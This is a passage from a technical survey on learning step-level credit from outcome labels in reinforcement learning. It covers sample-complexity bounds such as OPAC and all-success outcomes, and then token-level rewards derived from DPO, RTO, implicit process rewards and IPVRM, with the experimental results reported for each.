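*The Critical Horizon* (2026) examines what can be learned about a single step from outcomes. Without step labels, any test of a step's validity has to rely on its effect on outcomes. If a wrong step lowers the chance of success from 50 to 45 percent, a standard statistical test needs roughly 1,600 trajectories with the step and 1,600 without it to detect the difference reliably, whereas one reliable step label would show whether the step was valid. The lemma doesn't remove this difficulty, because its guarantee covers the returns of policies, not the rewards of individual steps. Errors of the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s) remain no matter how many outcome labels are collected, so a fitted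 reward can predict every return correctly and still assign a failure to the wrong step.

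## OPAC and the cost of one label per trajectory

Jia and colleagues proved that replacing step rewards with one outcome label per trajectory multiplies the data needed by at most a power of the horizon H, but they did not determine which power. Ren and Xie narrow the range of possible powers with an algorithm called OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic) and a lower bound that applies to any algorithm. In their main setting, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so returns and outcome labels range from 0 to H.

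An actor-critic algorithm alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. OPAC's critic consists of a per-step reward r and a Q-function f. In each round, OPAC fits r and f to the data to evaluate the current policy, then shifts the policy towards actions with high f values. As in Jia and colleagues' theorem, all the recorded trajectories must come from one Markov policy.

### The three terms of the objective

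For the current policy π, OPAC chooses the pair (f, r) that minimises

lead(π, f) + β · Bellman error(π, r, f) + β · label error(r)

The lead estimates how much better π is than the recorded behaviour. At each recorded step, it averages f over the actions π would choose in that state and subtracts f for the recorded action. It sums these differences over each trajectory and averages the sums over the data. If f is π's true Q-function, the expected lead equals J(π) − J(μ), by the performance difference lemma. Minimising the lead makes the critic pessimistic, because it favours explanations of the data in which π looks bad. The recorded behaviour serves as the baseline here, as the reference distribution does in FREEHAND.

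The Bellman error measures how consistent f and r are with the recorded transitions. The value f(s_h, a_h) should equal the step's reward plus the average of f at the next state under π. Each record shows only one next state, which adds noise. Suppose an action has reward 0 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. The correct f is 1/2, but its squared gap from the observed target, 0 or 1, is 1/4 on every record. OPAC therefore subtracts the smallest average squared gap that any function in the class achieves on the same targets. In this example, that minimum is also about 1/4, so the correct f gets an error of about 0.

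The label error is the average squared difference between a trajectory's label and the sum of its fitted rewards. The weight β determines how much accuracy the critic can trade for pessimism.

### Fitting the reward and the value together

Jia and colleagues' simpler procedure treats its fitted reward as recorded data, but OPAC's critic can lower a doubtful reward. Suppose the tea robot used a tray in one of 10,000 recorded trajectories, and the critic lowers the tray's fitted reward by 0.5. If the original fit was exact, the label error rises by only 0.000025. The lead of a policy that always uses the tray falls by about 0.5. The change therefore lowers the objective whenever β is below about 20,000, and the tray policy gets a poor rating.

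The same change slightly raises both the lead and the label error for a policy that never uses the tray, so the critic does not make it. OPAC therefore refits the reward in every round. It must refit the Q-function at the same time, because a lower reward at one step also lowers the value of the states that lead to it. FREEHAND achieves a similar effect with a strict confidence set instead of OPAC's penalty.

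The policy update multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on its rating, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1:

new π(a | s) ∝ old π(a | s) · exp(f(s, a) / η)

Suppose η is 1, two actions start with equal probability, and the critic rates the first higher by 1. The first action's probability rises to 73 percent, and a second round with the same ratings raises it to 88 percent. In the theorem, η is much larger, so the policy changes more slowly. This matters because the critic's ratings depend on the policy. If the policy jumped to the highest-rated action, that action's rating might fall in the next round and the policy might jump back.

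After K rounds, OPAC returns a mixture of all the policies. It picks one at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. The updates add an error of at most

H² · √( ln|A| / (2K) )

where |A| is the number of actions. With 10 steps and two actions, reducing this to 0.5 takes about 14,000 rounds, and η is then about 500. Every round also requires a search over all pairs of rewards and Q-functions. Ren and Xie ran no experiments, so OPAC's value so far lies in its guarantee.

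### How many trajectories are enough

The guarantee assumes that the candidate rewards include the true one and that the class of Q-functions can represent the value of every policy under consideration. It also assumes Bellman completeness for every candidate reward, not just the true one. With enough rounds, the loss is then at most of the order of

H² · √( C_sa(π*) / n )

where π* is the best policy. Getting within ε of the best return therefore takes on the order of H⁴ · C_sa(π*) / ε² trajectories. Only the best policy needs good coverage.

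Jia and colleagues' single-policy bound assumes returns between 0 and 1. Rescaled to returns between 0 and H, it is on the order of H⁵ · C_sa(π*) / ε² trajectories. OPAC needs fewer trajectories by a factor of H, partly because it uses a sharper version of the change of trajectory measure lemma, but it has to assume completeness.

The best β in the proof also depends on C_sa(π*), which a learner with fixed data doesn't know. Choosing β without regard to coverage still gives a guarantee, but the required number of trajectories then grows with the square of C_sa(π*).

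### A chain with no transitions to learn

Ren and Xie prove their lower bound with a chain of H steps. The state is the step number, so actions don't affect the next state. At each step, one of two actions has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, and which is which is unknown to the learner. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time, so C_sa is at most 2 for every policy. The label is H with probability equal to the return divided by H, and 0 otherwise.

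With 20 steps and a Δ of 0.1, switching from the wrong to the right action at one step raises the probability of a label of 20 by only half a percentage point. A standard statistical test would need about 157,000 trajectories with each action to detect this difference reliably. If each step instead had its own recorded reward of 0 or 1, the right action would earn a 1 in 55 percent of cases and the wrong one in 45 percent. About 390 trajectories with each action would then be enough, 400 times fewer.

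The proof makes Δ just small enough that n labels can't reveal the better action at most steps. It considers a set of chains in which any two differ in at least an eighth of their steps, and shows that a learner will often confuse them. Each step where the learned policy favours the wrong action costs at least Δ/2. In the worst case, the expected loss is at least

H² / (1,024 · √n)

so the number of trajectories must grow as H⁴/ε², even with constant coverage. The constant is too small for planning a dataset, and the proof applies only when n is at least 64H².

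Ren and Xie compare this with a 2021 lower bound of order H³/ε² for learning from step rewards. They conclude that learning from outcome labels requires H times as much data because each label compresses H rewards into one number.

The H³ bound can't come from this chain, which makes the comparison less direct. With step rewards, the learner's loss on the chain is on the order of 1/√n per step and H/√n in total, so it needs only about H²/ε² trajectories. Outcome labels therefore multiply the number of trajectories needed on the chain by about H², as the ratio of 400 for 20 steps suggests.

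Much of that extra data is needed because the label is noisy. A label that is always 0 or H has a variance of about H²/4, the largest possible for a label in that range. If the label were the sum of H independent rewards of 0 or 1, its variance would be about H/4, and the requirement on the chain would fall to the order of H³/ε². If it were the exact return, a few dozen trajectories would usually be enough to identify the best action at all 20 steps. A pass-or-fail verdict is therefore close to the worst case for a single label, while a precisely measured total can be nearly as good as step rewards.

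The upper and lower bounds also match less closely than their powers of H suggest. OPAC's bound hides a factor that is logarithmic in the number of candidate rewards. The chain has 2^H candidate rewards, so this factor grows linearly with H, and OPAC's guarantee for the chain requires on the order of H⁵/ε² trajectories. A learner that compares the average label after each action would need only H⁴/ε², so the extra factor of H is slack in OPAC's guarantee.

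### When the label is a comparison

To learn from preferences, OPAC replaces the label error with the logistic loss of a Bradley–Terry model and leaves everything else unchanged. In this model, the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability σ(γ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))), where γ measures how sharply the judge responds to differences in return. Ren and Xie say the resulting bound keeps the H² · √(C_sa(π*)/n) rate up to constants of the comparison model, but those constants depend on the horizon, and one grows exponentially with it.

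The important constant is

α_C = (γ²/2) · (smallest value of p(1 − p))

where p is the judge's win probability and the minimum covers all gaps in return between −H and H. The required number of comparisons is proportional to 1 + 1/α_C. As the gap grows, p approaches 0 or 1 and p(1 − p) shrinks towards 0. With γ = 1, 1/α_C equals 2(e^H + 2 + e^(−H)), which gives these factors:

| Range of returns | Factor in the number of comparisons |
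|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 11 |
| 0 to 5 | 302 |
| 0 to 10 | about 44,000 |
| 0 to 20 | about 970 million |

The other constant, c_C, has little effect on the bound. It grows roughly in proportion to γH and is between 46 and 49 when γ = 1 and H = 10. It enters the bound through the product c_C · H, which is then less than 500, while the main term has H⁴ = 10,000.

So for a fixed γ, the bound on the number of comparisons grows roughly as e^H · H⁴, which is still slower than the earlier bounds. For returns between 0 and 10, the corresponding factor is about 44,000 here and κ², or about 490 million, in FREEHAND's bound. Jia and colleagues' exponent, which already looked too large, is higher than FREEHAND's. The improvement comes from measuring errors by their effect on the log-likelihood. When one trajectory is far ahead, a change in the gap barely affects the win probability, but the judge's answers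 also vary less, so a small change in that probability is easier to detect.

The exponential factor disappears if the judge responds less sharply to each unit of return in longer episodes. The bound is smallest when γ is about 2.4/H, where the factor is about 4.6H² and the requirement grows as H⁶ instead of H⁴. Some of this increase seems avoidable. OPAC uses the same β for the Bellman error and the preference loss, so the preference constant α_C multiplies the H⁴ term. With separate weights, the same argument would apply α_C only to the smaller term, where it would still grow exponentially for a fixed γ.

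The factor is a worst case, like FREEHAND's κ. When Δ is small, every return in the chain is close to H/2, so every comparison falls on the steep part of the curve.

### When every step has to succeed

Adding up rewards is the wrong description of some tasks. A proof with one invalid step is invalid, however good the other steps are. Ren and Xie model this with an all-success outcome, in which each step's reward is 0 or 1 and the outcome is their product:

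R(τ) = r₁(s₁, a₁) · r₂(s₂, a₂) · … · r_H(s_H, a_H)

The outcome is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. It is both the label in the data and the quantity the learner tries to maximise.

The difference from the sum can matter even when almost every step succeeds. *The Critical Horizon* gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99 percent of the time. On average 99 steps are correct, but all 100 are correct only 37 percent of the time. Another process might get every step right in half of its episodes and 90 steps right in the others. It would average only 95 correct steps but succeed fully 50 percent of the time. A learner that maximises the sum would choose the first process, although the second finishes the task more often.

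All-success outcomes can also make learning from fixed data practically impossible. Return to the chain with two actions per step, and let a secret code specify the right action at each step. The behaviour policy still picks actions at random. The label is 1 if the trajectory matches the whole code and 0 otherwise. For any learner, Ren and Xie show that the worst-case expected loss is at least

(1/4) · (1 − n · 2^(1−H))

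With H = 20, guaranteeing a loss below 1/8 takes more than 2¹⁸ = 262,144 trajectories. Each further step doubles this number.

The argument compares two possible codes, which produce identical data unless a recorded trajectory matches one of them. A random trajectory does so with probability 2 in 1,048,576, so the chance that any of 262,144 trajectories does is at most one half. If none does, the learner can only guess, and for one of the two codes it guesses wrong at least half the time. A policy whose most likely actions don't match the code fails at least half the time. Multiplying these three bounds shows that, for one of the codes, the learned policy fails with probability at least 1/8.

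If the reward were recorded at every step, a single trajectory would be enough to determine the entire code, but with only the final label, a failure rules out just one of about a million codes. C_sa is 2 throughout, while C_traj is 1,048,576.

This is consistent with OPAC's guarantee, which covers outcomes that are sums. As with the six-digit code in the discussion of memory, adding one bit to the state would turn the outcome into a sum, but it would also raise C_sa to 1,048,576.

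Not every all-success task has this problem either. If the behaviour policy takes the right action 90 percent of the time at each step, it completes all 20 steps in about 12 percent of its trajectories, and C_traj is only about 8. Exponentially large values of C_traj come from data in which success is extremely rare. A language model that already solves some of the problems it attempts is much less affected than a random policy.

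### Two coefficients for the learnable cases

Ren and Xie also identify outcomes, other than sums, that a learner can handle. They require the outcome from each step onwards to have the form

(outcome from step h) = a(r_h) · (outcome from step h + 1) + b(r_h)

where a lies between 0 and 1, and neither a nor b changes too quickly with the reward. For a sum, a is 1 and b is the reward. For all-success, a is the reward and b is 0. This form lets the learner calculate average outcomes backwards from the last step. An outcome equal to the best single step's reward doesn't fit, because the average of a maximum generally differs from the maximum of the averages.

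Having the right form isn't enough, as the all-success chain shows. Two coefficients measure how much information about step rewards the outcome and the Bellman calculation lose. The reward process coefficient, κ_μ (a different quantity from FREEHAND's κ), concerns the labels. For two candidate rewards, it compares the differences between their steps with the difference between their outcomes:

κ_μ = the largest value of (sum over steps of the average squared difference in reward) / (average squared difference in outcome)

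The averages are over the recorded behaviour. A large κ_μ means that very different step rewards can produce nearly the same labels. In the 20-step code example, two codes that disagree at every step give a numerator of 20. Their outcomes differ on only two of the 1,048,576 trajectories, so κ_μ is over 10 million.

The Bellman inverse coefficient, χ_μ, has the same numerator. Its denominator is the total squared difference between the Bellman targets, which combine a step's reward with the estimated value of what follows. For a sum, the targets differ by exactly as much as the rewards, so χ_μ is 1. For all-success, the target is the reward multiplied by the later value. If the policy has only a 10 percent chance of completing the remaining steps, the targets for good and bad actions differ by a tenth as much as the rewards do, and the squared difference is a hundredth as large.

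A modified OPAC has a loss of at most the order of

V²L · [ √( κ_μ · H² · C_sa(π*) / n ) + √( χ_μ · H⁴ / n ) ]

V is the largest possible outcome, and L measures how quickly a and b change with the reward. The bound requires two coefficients because the learner has to recover step rewards from the labels and then plan with them. If the data included step rewards, κ_μ would be unnecessary.

This bound is useful when a trajectory's outcome still depends on its other steps after one mistake. In a milder version of the code, for example, a wrong action multiplies the outcome by 0.95 instead of ruining the task, so the worst 20-step trajectory still gets 0.36. If two candidate rewards disagree about one step, the ratio in κ_μ is about 2.6, compared with 524,288 for the strict code. Later values also stay well above zero, so χ_μ is moderate if the candidate Q-functions stay within the same limits.

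The general theorem doesn't cover every case of the earlier theorem for sums. For a sum, κ_μ is infinite if two candidate rewards differ only by potential-based shaping, because their totals agree on every trajectory. OPAC's original proof still holds in this case, but the general proof relies on recovering the rewards themselves, so it applies to sums only if no two candidates differ in this way.

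### Outcome labels with new data

A learner that can collect new trajectories doesn't depend on what a past policy happened to do. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study this case for sums of rewards, with returns between 0 and 1. In place of pessimism, their algorithm uses optimism, which directs the learner towards behaviour that might turn out well:

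1. Find the reward and Q-function that give the starting state the highest value, with penalties for Bellman error and label error.
2. For each h from 1 to H, run an episode that follows the best policy under that Q-function for h steps, then switches to a fixed reference policy.
3. Add the H trajectories and their labels to the data, and repeat.

If the optimistic estimate is right, the policy is good; otherwise, the new trajectories show the error. Switching policies at different steps also helps identify which part of the new behaviour changed the outcome.

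The number of trajectories needed is of the order of

C_cov · d · H³ / ε²

Here d measures the size of the function classes. The coverability, C_cov, is the state-action concentrability of the worst-covered policy under the best possible data distribution. In the two-action chain, C_cov is 2 because data with equal numbers of both actions cover every policy. Like OPAC's theorem, this one assumes realizability and Bellman completeness for all candidate rewards, but it does not require recorded data that cover a good policy. When returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and H, the bound grows as H⁵.

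Fitting the reward and the value jointly matters even more here. Chen and colleagues show that a learner can get stuck if it first fits a reward and then explores optimistically under it. A wrong reward can lead the learner to trajectories that never reveal the error, so in the worst case it fails however many episodes it runs.

When transitions are deterministic, the reward of a step equals Q*(s_h, a_h) − V*(s_{h+1}), so any candidate Q-function directly predicts the total reward of a trajectory. The algorithm can therefore fit Q-functions to the labels without a separate reward function, and the guarantee no longer requires completeness.

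Chen and colleagues also find problems in which learning from outcome labels takes exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards, even though the outcome is a plain sum, the horizon is 2 and the learner knows the transitions. Each reward is a generalized linear function, a fixed curve applied to a weighted sum of d features. Existing algorithms find a near-optimal policy after on the order of d²/ε² episodes when given step rewards, but any algorithm given only the total needs exponentially many in d.

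With step rewards, the learner can use the simple structure of each reward to avoid trying most actions. The sum of two nonlinear rewards may not have that structure. A sum of linear rewards is still linear, and much of the earlier work on outcome labels relied on this.

The positive result does not use this structure and depends on C_cov instead. Both results can hold only if C_cov is exponentially large in the hard problems, so no dataset of reasonable size could cover all the relevant policies. In the all-success example, by contrast, every state-action pair has good coverage, and the difficulty comes from how the outcome combines the steps.

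### Effects that fade before the outcome

The bounds for sums grow as a power of the horizon, while *The Critical Horizon* derives a limit on the horizon. It models a process such as a production line or a chain of reasoning, in which the final state determines whether the item passes or fails. The learner sees every intermediate state but not whether each step was correct. The relevant part of each state is a coarse summary, such as a quality grade or the meaning of a sentence. Items with different grades at one stage can receive the same grade at the next, so each stage obscures the effect of earlier ones.

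The model describes this blurring with a contraction rate η between 0 and 1. The statistical signal about step t shrinks in proportion to η^(H−t) before it reaches the outcome. The worked figures in *The Critical Horizon* follow the formula

critical horizon ≈ ln(n · Δ²) / ln(1/η)

where Δ² is the strength of the signal at the step itself. With 10,000 test items, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, the limit is about 47 steps. A 50-stage semiconductor line would then need at least one intermediate inspection, because its first stages are too far from the final test. With η = 0.90, the limit is 72 steps and the final test is enough. More data helps only slowly. At η = 0.85, ten times as many items extend the limit by 14 steps, and reaching 100 steps would take about 57 million items.

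Additive rewards have no such limit. In Ren and Xie's chain, the first step adds as much to the total as the last, so both are equally easy to learn about. The random all-success chain is closer to the fading model. With 20 steps, a right first action leads to success once in 524,288 attempts and a wrong one never does, so the outcome provides almost no information about the first action. *The Critical Horizon* notes that its setting falls outside Jia and colleagues' theorem because concentrability grows exponentially with the horizon.

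The limit applies to judging single steps, which OPAC doesn't need to do. If a step's effect has faded, getting that step wrong does little harm, and a policy can do well without learning about it. The limit matters more when each step must be correct, as in a proof, or when many small effects add up. It also matters more when a better policy would stop later steps from hiding the effect, as in the code example, where the first action determines whether success is possible but random later actions obscure this.

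*The Critical Horizon* uses the same argument to explain why value networks trained on outcomes often give nearly the same prediction for every early step. Under the model's assumptions, that is the best prediction the data support. Running several continuations from the same point helps, but the benefit is bounded because their results are correlated. If the correlation between any two is 0.1, even an unlimited number of continuations provides only as much information as about 10 independent ones, which extends the limit by 14 steps at η = 0.85.

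A label on an intermediate step restarts the decay, so a few of them can replace labels on every step. If all stages blur the signal equally, it is best to space the labels evenly. With η = 0.85 and 10,000 items, a 200-step process would need four evenly spaced inspections before the final test to keep every step within 47 steps of a label.

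## Token-level rewards from direct preference optimization

Labeling intermediate steps requires human effort or extra computation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) seems to make these labels unnecessary. It trains only on comparisons of complete responses, yet the trained model assigns a score to every token.

### The loss

Developers want high reward without letting the model drift far from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before preference training. They maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the reference. For a prompt x and a response y, the best policy has a closed form:

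π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

Both responses answer the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π* leaves a loss with no reward network:

loss = −ln σ( β ln( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β ln( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

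Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other one. Training begins with π equal to π_ref, so the loss starts at 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the preferred response becomes 10 times as probable as before, while the other becomes a tenth as probable, the loss falls to 0.49.

### One score for each token

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio in the loss is a sum with one term per token:

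score of token t = β ln( π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) )

where s_t is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The derivation above treats a complete response as a single action, so it gives these terms no meaning of their own. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat it in the token-level decision process, where each token has its own reward. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total from text s onwards, after subtracting the penalty. It satisfies

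V*(s) = β ln( average of exp([r(s, a) + V*(s′)]/β) over next tokens a from π_ref )

where s′ is the text after adding token a. The best policy is

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( [r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)] / β )

Taking logarithms gives the central result:

β ln( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

Each token's score is therefore its reward plus the change in V* from before the token to after it. This score is an advantage. It is also the true reward after potential-based shaping with V* as the potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a complete response, the intermediate values cancel, and the scores add up to the return minus V* at the prompt. The difference in total score between two responses to the same prompt therefore equals the difference in their returns. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can represent any token-level reward, up to shaping.

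Suppose a prompt asks for a date, and the model answers with three tokens: a day, a month and a year. The fully correct date earns a reward of ln 9, or about 2.20, and anything else earns 0. The reference model gets each token right half the time, and β is 1. After the right day and month, the value is ln((9 + 1)/2) = ln 5, or 1.61. After the right day alone it is ln((5 + 1)/2) = ln 3, and at the prompt it is ln((3 + 1)/2) = ln 2. The correct date then gets these scores:

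| Token | Reward | Value before | Value after | Score | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 75% |
| Month | 0 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 83% |
| Year | 2.20 | 1.61 | 0 | 0.59 | 90% |

In this example, only the first mistake gets a negative score under the exact optimal policy. A wrong day scores −0.69, and every token after it scores 0 because the response can no longer earn the reward. A wrong month after the right day scores −1.10, and a wrong year after the right day and month scores −1.61.

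The whole reward is given at the year, but the day and month also get positive scores because they keep the reward possible to get, so the scores don't show where it is given.

### Why real scores can mean less

The derivation assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end, and that each token leads to a known next state. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) show in *DPO Meets PPO* that when the next state is partly random, each step has an additional term, equal to the average value of the next state minus the value of the state that actually followed. In a conversation with several turns, for example, an unexpectedly helpful reply from the user raises the return but not the sum of the scores. The DPO loss then no longer matches the judge's preferences.

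The strongest assumption is that the trained model equals π*. This would hold if a flexible enough model were trained on unlimited comparisons covering every possible response. The token scores would then be unique because, as in CPL, the next-token probabilities after every partial text must add up to 1.

Real datasets hold only a few responses per prompt, and the loss depends only on their totals. Suppose people compare the correct date only with one that is wrong in all three places. An alternative model could give the right tokens probabilities of 90, 83 and 75 percent instead of 75, 83 and 90. After a wrong day, it could give the recorded wrong month 83 percent and the recorded wrong year 75 percent. Both models assign the same probability to each complete response, but their token scores differ:

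| Response | Model | Day | Month | Year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct date | π* | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.50 |
| Correct date | Alternative | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.50 |
| All three wrong | π* | −0.69 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| All three wrong | Alternative | −1.61 | 0.51 | 0.41 | −0.69 |

The alternative model gives positive scores to a wrong month and a wrong year. No number of comparisons between these two responses would rule it out, and a 500-token response allows far more such alternatives.

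Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *S2T-RLHF*. They argue that deriving token rewards from one score per response is ill-posed, because people judge whether a claim is correct or an instruction was followed, and isolated tokens often have no meaning that a person could judge. They also argue that dividing a noisy preference too finely can amplify the noise.

Even the sign of a score is hard to interpret. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average score of tokens sampled from the reference model is −β times a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference and trained models, so it is negative whenever the two differ. When developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, as they often do, even those responses should end up with negative scores on average. A score therefore indicates preference only when compared with the score of another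 response to the same prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues' direct evidence for credit assignment is qualitative. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The token-level scores changed mainly at the altered words. This is encouraging, but a few chosen examples can't show how often the scores identify the right words.

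A second experiment used the scores indirectly, by searching for the trained model's most probable text. If the model is optimal, this is the same as searching for the highest reward after the penalty. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percent, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as over-optimising an imperfect reward.

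### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong and colleagues use the scores as rewards for a second round of training. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a DPO model. It then runs proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on new responses. The usual setup gives PPO one learned reward at the last token. RTO gives each token

β₁ ln( π_dpo / π_ref ) − β₂ ln( π / π_ref )

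where π_dpo is the DPO model, π is the current policy, and each probability is that of the token given the text before it. The last token also gets the score of a small reward model that reads the whole response, which helps prevent extremely long or short answers.

The experiments started from a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and used UltraFeedback, a dataset of feedback on model responses. The table gives win rates on two chat benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. SimPO is another method that trains directly on preferences:

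| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.2% | 8.9% |
| DPO | 17.4% | 13.8% |
| PPO | 19.5% | 15.6% |
| SimPO | 25.5% | 15.2% |
| RTO | 27.0% | 21.4% |

RTO also matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data and kept improving as the data grew, while PPO levelled off early.

These results don't show that the token scores assign credit correctly. The token scores add up to the DPO model's score for the whole response, so giving that total as a single reward at the last token would leave the best policy unchanged. Without the small reward model, and with β₁ equal to β₂, the policy that maximises RTO's reward is the DPO model. With β₁ twice β₂, the best policy amplifies the changes DPO made. In the date example, the correct answer's probability would rise from 56 to 92 percent.

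RTO's advantage over DPO must therefore come from such exaggeration, the extra reward model, or the new responses and how PPO trains on them. RTO differs from the PPO baseline in the source of the reward as well as its placement. The baseline used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO combined DPO scores with a 1-billion-parameter one. Token-by-token rewards may still help PPO learn faster, as good shaping does.

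Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for token rewards. Suppose each of 20 positions has two possible tokens, and a strong language model gives its most likely response a probability of at least 1/8. A learner that is given only the reward of each complete response may have to try all 2²⁰ responses, or about a million. If it is given the true reward of every token, 16 responses are enough. But DPO computes its token scores from judgments of complete responses, so it doesn't supply the extra information that this argument assumes.

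### Implicit process rewards

A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, so solutions can be labelled correct or incorrect without human comparisons. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model on such labels and derive a reward for each step from it. They define the reward of a complete solution as β ln(π/π_ref), the same log-ratio as in DPO, and fit it with any of several losses, including the DPO loss on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions and cross-entropy, which treats σ(reward) as the probability that a single solution is correct. A step's reward is the sum of β ln(π/π_ref) over its tokens.

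Their justification is an identity. Add up the scores from the start of a solution to some point. The sum equals

β ln( average of exp(score of the complete solution / β) over the reference model's continuations )

In the date example, a quarter of the continuations after the right day complete the correct date and have a total score of 1.50, while the others total −0.69. The formula gives the day a score of 0.41, between the ordinary average of −0.14 and the maximum of 1.50. For given solution scores, the result approaches the average when β is large and the maximum when β is small.

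The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, including the alternative model that gives positive scores to wrong tokens. It shows that a partial score is consistent with the model's own scores for complete solutions, but does not establish whether those scores are right for solutions outside the training data.

Yuan and colleagues used 33,000 mathematics problems, with eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained their reward models from that same language model. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to test problems, scoring a solution by its worst step. The main baseline was their own version of Math-Shepherd, which labels a step by sampling continuations from it and checking their answers. The table averages accuracy over the three sample sizes and three language models that wrote the solutions:

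| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama's own probabilities, no reward training | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.8% |
| Best existing open reward models | 49.1% |
| Implicit rewards, cross-entropy loss | 48.4% |
| Implicit rewards, DPO loss | 50.4% |

Math-Shepherd took about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version, counting data collection and training. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO version didn't improve it. Yuan and colleagues caution that those labels are noisy, so the result doesn't show that step labels are useless. The choice of loss also mattered. A version with a third loss, KTO, averaged only 45.7 percent.

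The same models did badly when they had to solve problems themselves. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2 percent of the test problems before reward training, 28.6 percent after the cross-entropy version and 25.8 percent after the DPO version. An optimal policy for a reward that tracks correctness should solve at least as many as the reference model, on average. The drop is therefore strong evidence that these models were far from π*, even though they ranked solutions well. It may have happened because training moved probability to responses outside the data, as can happen in CPL.

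Cross-entropy is also a problem when the reference model always solves a task, because all its solutions should then get a positive score, but no model can raise the probability of all of them at once.

### Testing whether the scores find mistakes

Picking the best complete solution doesn't require knowing which step went wrong, so in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used ProcessBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find the faulty step in a mathematical solution. They compared their own method, IPVRM, with DPO scores and Yuan and colleagues' cross-entropy version.

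IPVRM keeps the log-ratio but changes what it learns to predict. At every point in a solution, training pushes the average score so far up if the solution ends correctly and down if it fails. This needs no step labels. Over many solutions, a partial text that usually leads to failure gets a low score. The table gives average F1 scores on ProcessBench, where 100 is perfect. Q-RM is a reward model that doesn't use the log-ratio:

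| Base model | DPO scores | Cross-entropy version | Q-RM | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

With Llama 3.2 1B, the cross-entropy version and IPVRM were almost equally good at picking complete solutions, with average accuracies of 8.4 and 8.6 percent, but their F1 scores for finding mistakes differed by 6 points. A model's ability to rank complete solutions is therefore poor evidence that it assigns credit correctly to individual steps. The result suggests that much of the poor credit assignment comes from the training target rather than the log-ratio itself.

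With Qwen3-0.6B, giving more weight to the early parts of a solution during IPVRM training raised the F1 score from 39.1 to 40.1 but lowered accuracy at picking solutions to MATH-500 problems from 45.2 to 43.1 percent. Giving more weight to the late parts had the opposite effect on both measures.

ProcessBench solutions are formatted differently from the training solutions, so the test measures error location and the effect of a new format together. Gao and colleagues suggest that sequence-level training lets scores depend on formatting that happens to accompany correct answers. They cite earlier analyses in which log-ratio rewards relied on superficial word choices and generalised worse than ordinary reward models.

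They also tested the scores in reinforcement learning. Their basic algorithm, GRPO, samples several solutions to each problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. PRIME, an online successor to Yuan and colleagues' method that Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses implicit rewards during reinforcement learning and keeps updating the reward model on new outcome labels. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems:

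| Base model | GRPO | PRIME | GRPO with DPO scores | GRPO with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.4% | 34.3% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 9.9% |

PRIME beat GRPO on the two Qwen models and lost to it on the two Llama models, each time by less than a point. Adding DPO scores to GRPO improved results on two of the four models and worsened them on the others. IPVRM improved results on all four, although the gain on the larger Llama model was negligible. A rival team ran PRIME for this comparison, so the results aren't conclusive about it, but they give little reason to expect a reliable gain from implicit scores when training constrains only their total.

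### What the DPO guarantee loses in text

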